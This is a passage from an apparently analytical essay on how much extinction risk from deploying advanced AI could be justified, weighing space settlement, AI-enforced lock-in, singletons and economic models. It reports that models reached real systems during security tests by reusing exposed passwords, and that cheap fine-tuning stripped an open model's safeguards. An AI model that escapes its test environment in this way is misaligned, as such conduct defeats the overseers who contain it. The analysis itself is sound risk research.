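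Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that not every settlement has to survive. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and cut themselves off. Hostile software has to be received to do harm, so a settlement that refused all contact could be hard to infect. Long distances would also make wars difficult and often pointless. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 89%.

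That calculation fails if one event could destroy them all, and several commenters on Rendall's post feared this. One argued that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could also reach the other planets, where settlements would be more fragile. Another pointed out that settlers would need advanced technology to stay alive and might depend on Earth for supplies. Rendall does not conclude that people should settle space, since doing so might create worse dangers or spread suffering.

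The objection about AI matters less here, because the background risk already excludes advanced AI. Engineered pandemics make up more than a third of that risk on Ord's figures, and a settlement that accepted no visitors would have a good chance of escaping one. Space settlement could therefore do more to protect a world without advanced AI than Thorstad's discussion suggests. The main problem is timing, because Rendall shows how isolated settlements might survive, but not that self-sufficient ones could exist within two centuries. If they took ten centuries, the permitted risk would be 54%.

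### When nobody knows whether the danger will end

In a follow-up post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. This estimate is a personal judgement and includes security from a benign superintelligence, so the chance without AI should be lower. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities on the AI version of the hypothesis, David Bernard mentions space settlement and other technologies as possible ways out of the dangerous period, and calls for more research on them.

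Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger ends in two centuries, and that otherwise it lasts forever. Humanity's chance of reaching security without AI is then 43%. If successful AI were sure to bring security, the permitted risk from AI would be about 57%. If the chance that the danger ends in two centuries were only 10%, the permitted risk would be about 91%. Doubts that growth, wisdom or space settlement will end the danger therefore raise the permitted risk, because they lower the estimated chance of reaching security without AI.

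But AI might not end the danger either. Someone who thinks the danger has a 10% chance of ending by itself, and that successful AI has only a 20% chance of ending it, should accept a risk of about 57% rather than 91%.

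## Judging whether advanced AI could bring later risk near zero

Humanity has an even chance of surviving *T* years if its yearly risk stays at about 0.69/*T*. For a million years, that is about seven in ten million. Ord's figures imply a risk of roughly 0.077% a year without advanced AI, so successful AI would have to cut the yearly risk by a factor of about 1,100.

| Even odds of surviving for | Highest yearly risk | Improvement on Ord's non-AI estimate |
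|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 7 in 100,000 | 11-fold |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | 1,100-fold |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion | 1.1 million-fold |

The million-year level is lower than the risk from nature alone. Ord puts the risk from natural dangers at one in 10,000 a century, or one in a million a year. At that rate, a species facing only natural dangers would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To reach the million-year level, AI would therefore have to remove nearly every human-made danger and also provide some protection from asteroids and supervolcanoes.

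If the risk went back to Ord's level for just 1,000 of the million years, the chance of surviving the whole period would drop from 50% to about 23%.

A much smaller reduction in later risk can be enough to justify building AI. If the alternative is never to build it, a tenfold cut in the yearly risk would justify accepting a transition risk of up to 90%. If humanity can wait while safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, the highest acceptable transition risk is about 0.7%, and it is nearly the same whether AI cuts the later yearly risk tenfold or eliminates it. But the tenfold cut has to last. If the old danger returned after 1,000 years, the limit in the first case would fall from 90% to 40%.

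### Defences against known dangers

Most of the reasons on Shulman's list in the EA Forum entry are about protecting against particular disasters. Barriers and sterilisation would back up cheap pathogen detection, and advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter, the cold and dark that could follow a nuclear war.

Bringing the existential risk from nuclear war near zero looks achievable. Ord estimates that risk at one in 1,000 a century, or about one in 100,000 a year, which is about 14 times the entire yearly allowance in the million-year case. Most of the excess might be removed if a few countries could feed themselves without much sunlight. They could manage that without superhuman AI, which would mainly help them do it sooner.

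The risk from engineered pandemics is harder to bring near zero. Suppose someone makes one serious attempt each century to release a pathogen that could kill everyone, and half the yearly risk allowance is set aside for pandemics. The defences must then fail less than once in 29,000 attempts. Three layers that failed independently and each let through 3% of attacks would together let through one in 37,000, which meets the target. But a capable attacker would look for a pathogen that defeats all three at once. If one attack in 1,000 did so, the failure rate would be almost thirty times too high.

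Humanity can avoid extinction without stopping the outbreak if several thousand people survive somewhere, with filtered air and stored food, and can start again. Near-zero extinction risk is therefore more plausible than it would be if every city had to be safe.

All these defences protect against dangers that people have already identified. If AI eliminated every named danger in Ord's table but left the unforeseen ones untouched, the yearly risk would still be 0.034%, and the permitted risk from building AI would be 56% if the alternative were never building it. To reduce the yearly risk further, AI would have to deal with threats that nobody can describe yet, which the more ambitious mechanisms are meant to do.

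### AI that stops hostile AI

Shulman's list includes aligned AI that would block threats from misaligned AI. It could watch for dangerous experiments, find weaknesses before attackers did and act faster than any police force. It would need to stay ahead of every hostile system built later, including systems that criminals or governments had trained to cause harm. Its successors would also have to be aligned, and any chance that one is misaligned counts toward the later risk unless *p* already covers it.

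The defenders would start with an advantage, because they could have most of the world's chips and would usually see a new capability in their own laboratories before it spread. We can partly measure how long that head start lasts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, compared the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. In its 2025 tests of hacking ability, the open-weight models were six to ten months behind. The gap later narrowed, but the institute warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability.

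A few months is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not to put air filters in the world's buildings or to make and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. An aligned AI with a lead that short might therefore protect computers much better than it protects people from new pathogens, unless it also kept others from getting the dangerous capability.

### Treaties that AI enforces

Governments break treaties, inspectors miss hidden sites, and later leaders stop caring about promises their predecessors made. Shulman imagines AI police systems doing better for billions of years. They would have to detect a small secret laboratory, have the power to close it, and keep interpreting the treaty the same way while people with strong incentives to change it tried to do so.

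Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grantmaker, made long-term stability part of the case that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky listed it among the weakest parts of that case and called the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later gave a much fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do at least the intellectual work that people can.

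Human institutions drift from their original aims because members die, records get lost and new members reinterpret the rules. AI could avoid these problems. The founders could store digital copies of a detailed description of the institution's aims in many places and have AI systems pursue those aims. When a system drifted, others could compare it with the stored original and restore it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

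Random decay needn't defeat it. Suppose each copy of the record has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and every year the system restores whatever version most copies agree on. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in a given year is about three in a million. Adding copies takes almost no extra resources, and with five the chance falls to about one in 100 million, well below the million-year allowance.

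Copying doesn't correct mistakes in the original, though. If the founders defined forbidden weapons too narrowly, the institution would enforce that definition exactly. They could include a way to amend the rules, but then anyone who took control of the amendment process could dismantle the institution.

The argument also requires those who hold most of the world's economic and military power to agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. *AGI and Lock-in* is about what technology would make feasible, so anyone who needs a probability for premise 2 must also estimate how likely people are to do this, and to do it well.

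### A single power at the top

Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton", a term that *What is lock in* traces to his 2005 paper *What is a Singleton?* A singleton could be a world government or a single AI system. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligent system might get far enough ahead of its competitors to form one.

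He expected a well-built superintelligence to lower the risk in two ways. It would be more capable than people, so it would make fewer mistakes with new technology and take precautions more competently. If it were also a singleton, it would eliminate dangers that come from rivalry, such as wars and technology races. He thought a patient singleton that took existential risk seriously could settle much of the reachable universe without extraordinary abilities, provided nobody opposed it.

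With no rivals left, the danger would come mainly from the singleton's own errors, which nobody outside it could correct. If it made one decision a century that could cause an existential catastrophe, it would have to get fewer than one in 14,000 of them wrong. A world of many powers has more wars, but the powers are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives this as its example of how AI could end the time of perils, but sets it aside because replying would mean addressing conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are hard to cover in one paper. His later work includes a paper against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond humanity's. He discusses that paper in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into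 AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025.

Thorstad's argument against the singularity mainly weakens the single-power route. If he is right, one system is less likely to get so far ahead that it becomes a singleton. But AI that improved steadily could still enforce a treaty or run a pandemic warning system, and even explosive improvement might not keep anyone safe.

### Nielsen's objection

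In a 2025 talk, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that even aligned superintelligence could make the world more dangerous. A system that understands nature deeply will help people do harm as well as good, because the same knowledge serves both. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have developed the electronics and biology without learning what was needed for the weapons.

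Developers already train their systems, to some extent, to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable because armies won't accept an AI that withholds useful information from them, and neither will people who believe in open access to knowledge. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

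Nielsen most fears a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. His candidates include mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. Even a superintelligence that never went rogue could find in a few years a recipe that people would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have discovered. He counts alignment work as part of the problem, because it makes superintelligence easier to sell and so speeds up its development.

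Nielsen's objection implies a higher value of *a* in the formula. Suppose successful AI eliminated all the dangers in Ord's non-AI estimate but made new weapons so easy to build that they added a risk of 0.05% a year. The permitted risk would be 35% if the alternative were never to build AI, but 0.25% if humanity could wait while safety work cut the transition risk by 10% a year. If the new weapons added 0.077% a year, no transition risk would be worth taking for the sake of safety. Thorstad argues of the time-of-perils hypothesis in general that if present technology makes the world dangerous, more powerful technology should make it more dangerous, unless people learn to manage it.

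One reply is that developers could align superintelligence to a principle that rules out dangerous discoveries, such as never developing a technology faster than human institutions can cope with it. A superintelligence could probably predict many dangers in advance, as people have. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists warned against mirror bacteria before anyone had made them. But the principle would restrain only the systems aligned to it. Someone would still have to stop others from building AI without it, which would again require treaty enforcement or a single power.

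Nielsen takes more seriously the reply that societies respond to problems as they arise, and will have AI to help. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working for a while, but he thinks institutions may not cope with a rapid series of new weapons. Experts can badly misjudge even one. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

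I think the objection succeeds against one common form of premise 2, in which solving alignment is enough to make *a* very small, because people would still have powerful tools and their existing conflicts. The objection is much weaker if someone also expects AI-enforced limits on what anyone can build, but they then have to defend those limits.

### A vulnerable world

Nielsen's worry builds on Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that humanity will eventually draw it if research continues.

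"By default" means while the world remains roughly as it is now. Governments cannot reliably stop people from doing forbidden things, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make at home. If only one person in 100 million wanted to use one, there would be 80 such people in the world, and police would have to stop almost all of them every year.

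His remedies are much stronger global governance and much stronger policing, with surveillance that could prevent anyone from using such a technology. He doesn't conclude that governments should introduce them immediately, and he recognises that they carry serious dangers.

The hypothesis is of limited use in this calculation for two reasons. First, Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at about the death of 15% of the world's people, or a halving of the world economy for more than ten years. Humanity could survive many such events, so only the fraction that would permanently ruin its future should count in *a* or *b*. Second, people in a world without advanced AI would keep doing research and could draw black balls too, so a believer in the hypothesis should raise both risks. Whether the risk is lower with advanced AI depends on whether AI does more to make the policing possible or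 to speed up the drawing of black balls.

The timing of the discoveries also matters. Suppose twenty dangerous discoveries lie ahead, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity, for a combined risk of about 18%. If AI produced all twenty within a few years of deployment, an estimate of the transition risk that stopped on the first day would omit this 18%, and so would an estimate of later risk that began a century afterwards. The risk from those early years should be included in either *p* or *a*.

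### Several rival AI powers

Advanced AI would more easily bring risk near zero if one aligned system or coalition were in charge, but several countries and companies may reach similar abilities at about the same time. They could deter one another, as nuclear powers do, but deterrence depends on each side believing it could strike back. AI might let one side find and disable the other's weapons, and rapid progress could turn a small lead into a large one before the other side noticed. Either would give a worried government a reason to attack early.

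Advanced AI might lower later risk by helping rivals avoid conflict. It could make inspections cheap enough for rivals to trust an agreement. If two powers' AI systems predicted that war would be ruinous, the powers could settle instead. They could also build a shared successor to their systems that pursued a compromise between their aims. Each option requires that neither side cheats before the agreement is in place.

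Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable situation. This is plausible, since unstable arrangements by definition don't last. But the stable situation could be extinction or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

Suppose that in each century after successful deployment the world has a 10% chance of settling into a safe and decent order, a 7% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of falling under a permanent tyranny, and otherwise continues as it was. The chance that it eventually reaches the decent order is 10/(10 + 7 + 3), or 50%. Improving those odds requires making the decent order more likely relative to the two bad outcomes. Passing through the unstable period more quickly would not improve them if it sped up all three outcomes equally.

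### Safety under a permanent bad regime

A dictatorship could make extinction very unlikely by monitoring every laboratory, forbidding private computers and preventing all wars. If it also kept most people in misery forever, or permanently closed off most of what humanity could have become, it would be an existential catastrophe. The chance that AI leads to such a dictatorship therefore belongs in *p*, alongside the chance that AI kills everyone.

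A regulator who counts only extinction wrongly leaves a permanent tyranny out of *p* and treats the tyranny's low risk of extinction as a low *a*. Suppose advanced AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of bringing such a tyranny, for a total transition risk of 15%. If humanity must deploy now or never, and the dangerous period would otherwise end in two centuries, the permitted risk is about 14%. Deployment fails that test, but it would seem to pass easily to a regulator who counted only the 5% risk of extinction.

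Any mechanism above that would make a good order last would also preserve a bad one. Past tyrants died, lost wars or depended on soldiers who could refuse orders. An AI-based institution with reliable copies of its aims could avoid all of these limits. Someone who finds *AGI and Lock-in* persuasive therefore has reason to both lower *a* and raise *p*.

Stronger enforcement has the same double effect. The surveillance needed to stop one person in 100 million from building a weapon would also let a government find every dissident. Stronger enforcement is worthwhile only if the fall in *a* outweighs the rise in *p*. If it cut later risk from 0.01% to 0.001% a year but raised transition risk from 5% to 15%, humanity's expected future would grow from 9,500 years to 85,000. Over a horizon of 1,000 years, though, humanity's chance of avoiding both extinction and tyranny would fall from 86% to 84%.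 As in the original argument, the reason to take the immediate risk is the far future.

Not every imposed order would be catastrophic. A world authority might forbid a few weapons and leave people free in other respects, and some losses would be too small or temporary to count as catastrophic. People will disagree about which regimes permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so anyone who quotes a value for *p* should say which regimes it includes.

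### Attack and defence in 2026

Computer security gives the best current evidence on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. That April, the institute had reported the first model to get through even a small, weakly defended network.

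According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's staff had checked the design of the new network against likely threats and had not planted any way in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

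The test also favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement on challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

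Defenders are using AI too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Linux's maintainers, whose operating system runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of such flaws.

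That changed somewhat within weeks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the centre had observed this rise since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses in organisations that had neglected basic precautions, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, AI seems to be increasing ordinary attacks more than creating new kinds.

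In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely. An attacker usually doesn't mind if an automated tool breaks something, whereas a hospital cannot let one experiment with its systems. More worryingly, the article also reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. A developer that cannot reliably keep a model inside a test is not yet ready to rely on AI to police the world.

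How safe the world becomes also depends on how people handle dangerous discoveries. Suppose a company's internal model found a way to break a widely used encryption method. The company could keep the details secret, warn the government and the people who maintain the affected systems, and give them time to switch to a safer method.

That would be roughly what Nielsen's critics hope for, but it would work only if the company was ahead of its competitors and chose to be careful. A less careful rival might make the same discovery before the switch was finished.

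### From months to centuries

In the long run, AI could favour the defenders of software, because a program contains a finite number of flaws and a developer with a good enough AI might find them all before release. People cannot redesign the human body quickly to remove its vulnerabilities to disease. Evidence that AI makes computers safer would therefore be only weak evidence that it protects against engineered pandemics. Attacks on company networks are also far less severe than extinction.

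Forecasts in this field also become outdated quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the pace had surprised the institute. The official British assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, projects the threat only to 2028.

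Even a record with no catastrophes could not establish that the risk is as low as premise 2 requires. If *n* years pass without a catastrophe, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. After a century, that limit would be about 3% a year. Showing that the risk was below seven in ten million would take more than four million years without a catastrophe.

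Engineers sometimes claim very low failure rates without waiting to observe the whole system fail. They test the parts of an aircraft separately, measure how often each fails and calculate how often all the backups would fail together. A similar calculation for AI-based security could test detectors, shelters and enforcement systems one at a time. It would be worth doing, and it might support a claim of a tenfold reduction in a particular danger. But the method works best when the parts fail independently and the engineers know how they can fail. Security against intelligent opponents and undiscovered technologies meets neither condition, so any estimate of *a* will have to rest mostly on judgement.

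## Deciding whose lives count and who must agree

The limits so far depend only on whether humanity survives, so they leave out ordinary deaths, such as those from cancer. Bostrom counts these deaths in his 2026 paper. His models calculate the deployment date that would give people now alive the longest and best lives, and they give no weight to anyone born later.

### From humanity's survival to life expectancy

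Bostrom first compares deploying advanced AI now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that successful AI would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people alive today would live another 1,400 years on average.

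If AI kills everyone at once with probability *p*, deploying it gives people an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 if nobody builds it. These are equal when *p* is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. To allow for better lives as well as longer ones, Bostrom multiplies each year by its quality, *q*₀ before AI and *q*₁ after it. With *m*₀ and *m*₁ as the yearly death rates before and after, the break-even risk is

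*p\** = 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after AI were twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Apart from quality, this is the earlier formula 1 − *a*/*b* with death rates in place of extinction risks. The same change makes the limit for when humanity can wait (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*). The table compares the two views when safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year.

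| | People now alive | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without AI | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Yearly risk after successful AI | 0.07% | 0.001% |
| Permitted risk if the alternative is never to build | 97% | 99% |
| Permitted risk if humanity can wait | 19% | 0.9% |
| Best delay if the transition risk starts at 20% | 8 months | 29 years |

The two views nearly agree when the alternative is never to build AI, but they differ about twentyfold when humanity can wait. A year of delay carries a 0.1% risk of human extinction and, in this model, a 2.5% risk of death for the average living person.

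Waiting 29 years to deploy advanced AI, rather than eight months, raises humanity's chance of reaching safety from 81% to 96%. But it cuts the life expectancy of people now alive from about 1,120 years to 690, because half of them die before AI can help.

In Bostrom's model, a compromise between the interests of present and future people can make humanity considerably safer. In a discussion of his paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 20% example, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months and deploy at a risk of 6%, which raises humanity's chance of reaching safety from 81% to 93%. Waiting somewhat longer than is best for people alive now reduces their life expectancy only slightly at first, because the extra safety saves almost as many lives as the delay loses.

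Other commenters called the 1,400 years arbitrary. But even if successful AI made people immortal, the limit with waiting would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because a longer life also makes it worse to die in a rushed deployment. One commenter was therefore wrong to think that a million years would make immediate deployment best in all but extreme cases.

### Why people now alive would accept more risk

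Almost all of Bostrom's higher limit of 19% comes from AI curing ageing, and little from ending a time of perils. Suppose existential risk accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the 2.5% yearly death rate. If successful AI removes that risk but does nothing about ageing, people now alive should accept a transition risk of at most 4% when the alternative is never to build AI, and 0.8% when humanity can wait. If AI instead cures ageing and leaves existential risk unchanged, the limits are 93% and 18%.

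The 2.5% rate is also too high for the near future. It spreads deaths evenly over the remaining 40 years, ignoring that old people are more likely than children to die soon. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the limit falls from 19% to about 6%. Safety work would take around 11 years to reduce the risk from 20% to that level, or somewhat less, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, at least a fifth of them would die during a 29-year wait.

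Medical progress without advanced AI would also lower the limit on acceptable risk. If it halved the 2.5% death rate, people now alive should accept a risk of up to 10%. If it cut the rate by nine tenths, their limit would be 1.7%, not far from the limit for humanity as a whole. Bostrom models a fall in mortality as a variation on his main case and says a foreseeable breakthrough could justify waiting decades. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one commenter called a glaring omission.

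Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that technicians could preserve the brains of people who die now, until medicine can revive them. Replying to a similar suggestion, Bostrom said that present methods have at least a decent chance of being good enough, but that hardly anyone signs up. Low uptake makes preservation less promising as a way to save most people, but it is a poor excuse for someone who has not signed up and would risk everyone's life to extend their own.

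### Discounting, caution and safety tests

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. These are his results when safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, with each row keeping the assumptions above it:

| Assumption | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk | Risk at which to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount future years at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
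| Life after AI is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 18–21% |

Discounting the future favours waiting at first, because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. Once life after AI is much better than life now, discounting can favour moving sooner, since an impatient person dislikes putting off the improvement. However good that life is, the limit on acceptable risk at these discount rates cannot exceed 34%.

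The last row allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom assumes that the value of a life rises with the 0.74th power of its discounted, quality-adjusted length. A person with that preference would take the coin flip only if winning multiplied that length by more than about 2.6. Without discounting, this mild caution would lower the original 97% only to 93%.

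The delays lengthen when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay on life expectancy alone is 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3, but his formula gives 31.)

Bostrom also models the burst of safety progress he expects once researchers can study a finished system. In one scenario, they cut the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to finish the two fast phases and nearly halve the risk. If it starts at 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years.

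If the finished system is still five years away, Bostrom's decision-maker would often skip those years if possible and pause at the end. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The first half of that advice does not apply to humanity as a whole. If safety work would cut the risk by 10% a year, living through those five years before the same pause, rather than skipping them, would lower the risk at deployment from about 10% to 6% while adding only 0.5% in background risk.

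Bostrom's model of safety tests starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at deployment from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%, because systems that keep passing are deployed sooner. The tests help in both cases, but Bostrom notes that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so they would be little use for enforcing a limit near 1%.

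He says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He had also planned to analyse the best timing for humanity's survival, but left this out to keep the paper from getting longer. When a critic objected to the narrow focus, he replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, only as part of a more plausible mixture of views.

### Growth against extinction

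In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for getting richer. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones made up both numbers to illustrate the trade-off.

The answer depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. For the United States, he puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six times as much. At a yearly risk of 1%, another year of AI therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and brings a 10% gain. As people get richer, they value life more and the cost rises. They should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because the cost then equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the start, so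 they should never use the AI.

How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ).

| Effect of doubling income on the value of another dollar | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it (γ = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Cuts it to a quarter (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
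| Cuts it to an eighth (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Economists use all three values, so a technical choice about the value of money moves the acceptable risk from 2% to 33%.

It also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone with half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much up to 0.8%.

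Jones's richer model has a single risk at the moment of deployment, with 2% growth if nobody deploys AI. It gives these limits:

| | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little in the lower rows because happiness is capped there. With γ = 2, if a year of life today is worth six units, no amount of money can make it worth more than seven. The gain from longer life isn't capped, since living twice as long gives twice as many good years. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year therefore raises the limit from 4.9% to 29%.

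Jones leaves out the time of perils, but the model can easily include it, because a yearly risk of extinction shortens life expectancy just as the ordinary risk of death does. If successful AI also removed a background risk of 0.1% a year, the limit for 10% growth with γ = 2 would roughly double, from 4.9% to about 10%. This increase is far smaller than the one from halving the death rate.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, a planner who hardly discounts future generations should accept almost no risk, because so much is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, every later generation benefits too, and the limit in one of Jones's examples is over 90%. That limit is so high partly because the example holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example with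 a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's simpler model, which assumed no growth except while people use AI. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year after they stop, and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1 and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. In another case it falls to zero.

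Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause helps only if extra income loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. It raises the value of the future by 3.3% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in bad ones. If the planner can choose the length, the best pause lasts 5 or 13 years in some cases.

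In August 2025, Houlden reported a mistake in the code behind those last results. The code had found the best choice among similar ones rather than the best overall. The corrected code finds that pausing is worthwhile in more cases, so the table in the post, which Houlden left unchanged, understates the case for a pause. None of these models includes the possibility that AI ends other existential risks, so they cannot show whether a pause is worthwhile under the time-of-perils argument.

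### Everyone's risk or some people's deaths

Bostrom writes in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, so long as the survivors live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain death of 97% of people monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because about 240 million people would be left to carry on. The 97% chance of extinction must therefore be even worse.

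Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Some egalitarians also care that a lottery over who dies gives people very unequal outcomes, even though their chances are equal.

The reply about inequality is fair, since nobody is sacrificed for somebody else's benefit when everyone shares the danger and the reward. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is weaker, because a company that deploys a system it believes has a 20% chance of killing everyone is imposing that risk on them. The commenter also pointed out that deployment can still be the best choice at high risk under Bostrom's later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the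 best time to deploy under the life-expectancy model is when the risk reaches 32%.

Jones admits the same problem. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He says many people feel that extinction is worse, and accounting for that would lower his limits on acceptable risk.

Bostrom's basic model also values every failure at zero, which makes a quick death the worst possible outcome. Several commenters feared that whoever controls AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there is a 10% chance of 1,400 years as bad as Bostrom's good years are good, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 97% to 77% when the alternative is never to build AI.

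### Leaving out future people

The sharpest dispute under Bostrom's paper was with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone willing to kill others to stay alive, which he called "deeply sociopathic." He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. The go-or-never model does have this implication, since it requires only a 3% chance of success to favor the gamble, and nobody would be here now if an earlier generation had taken such a gamble and lost.

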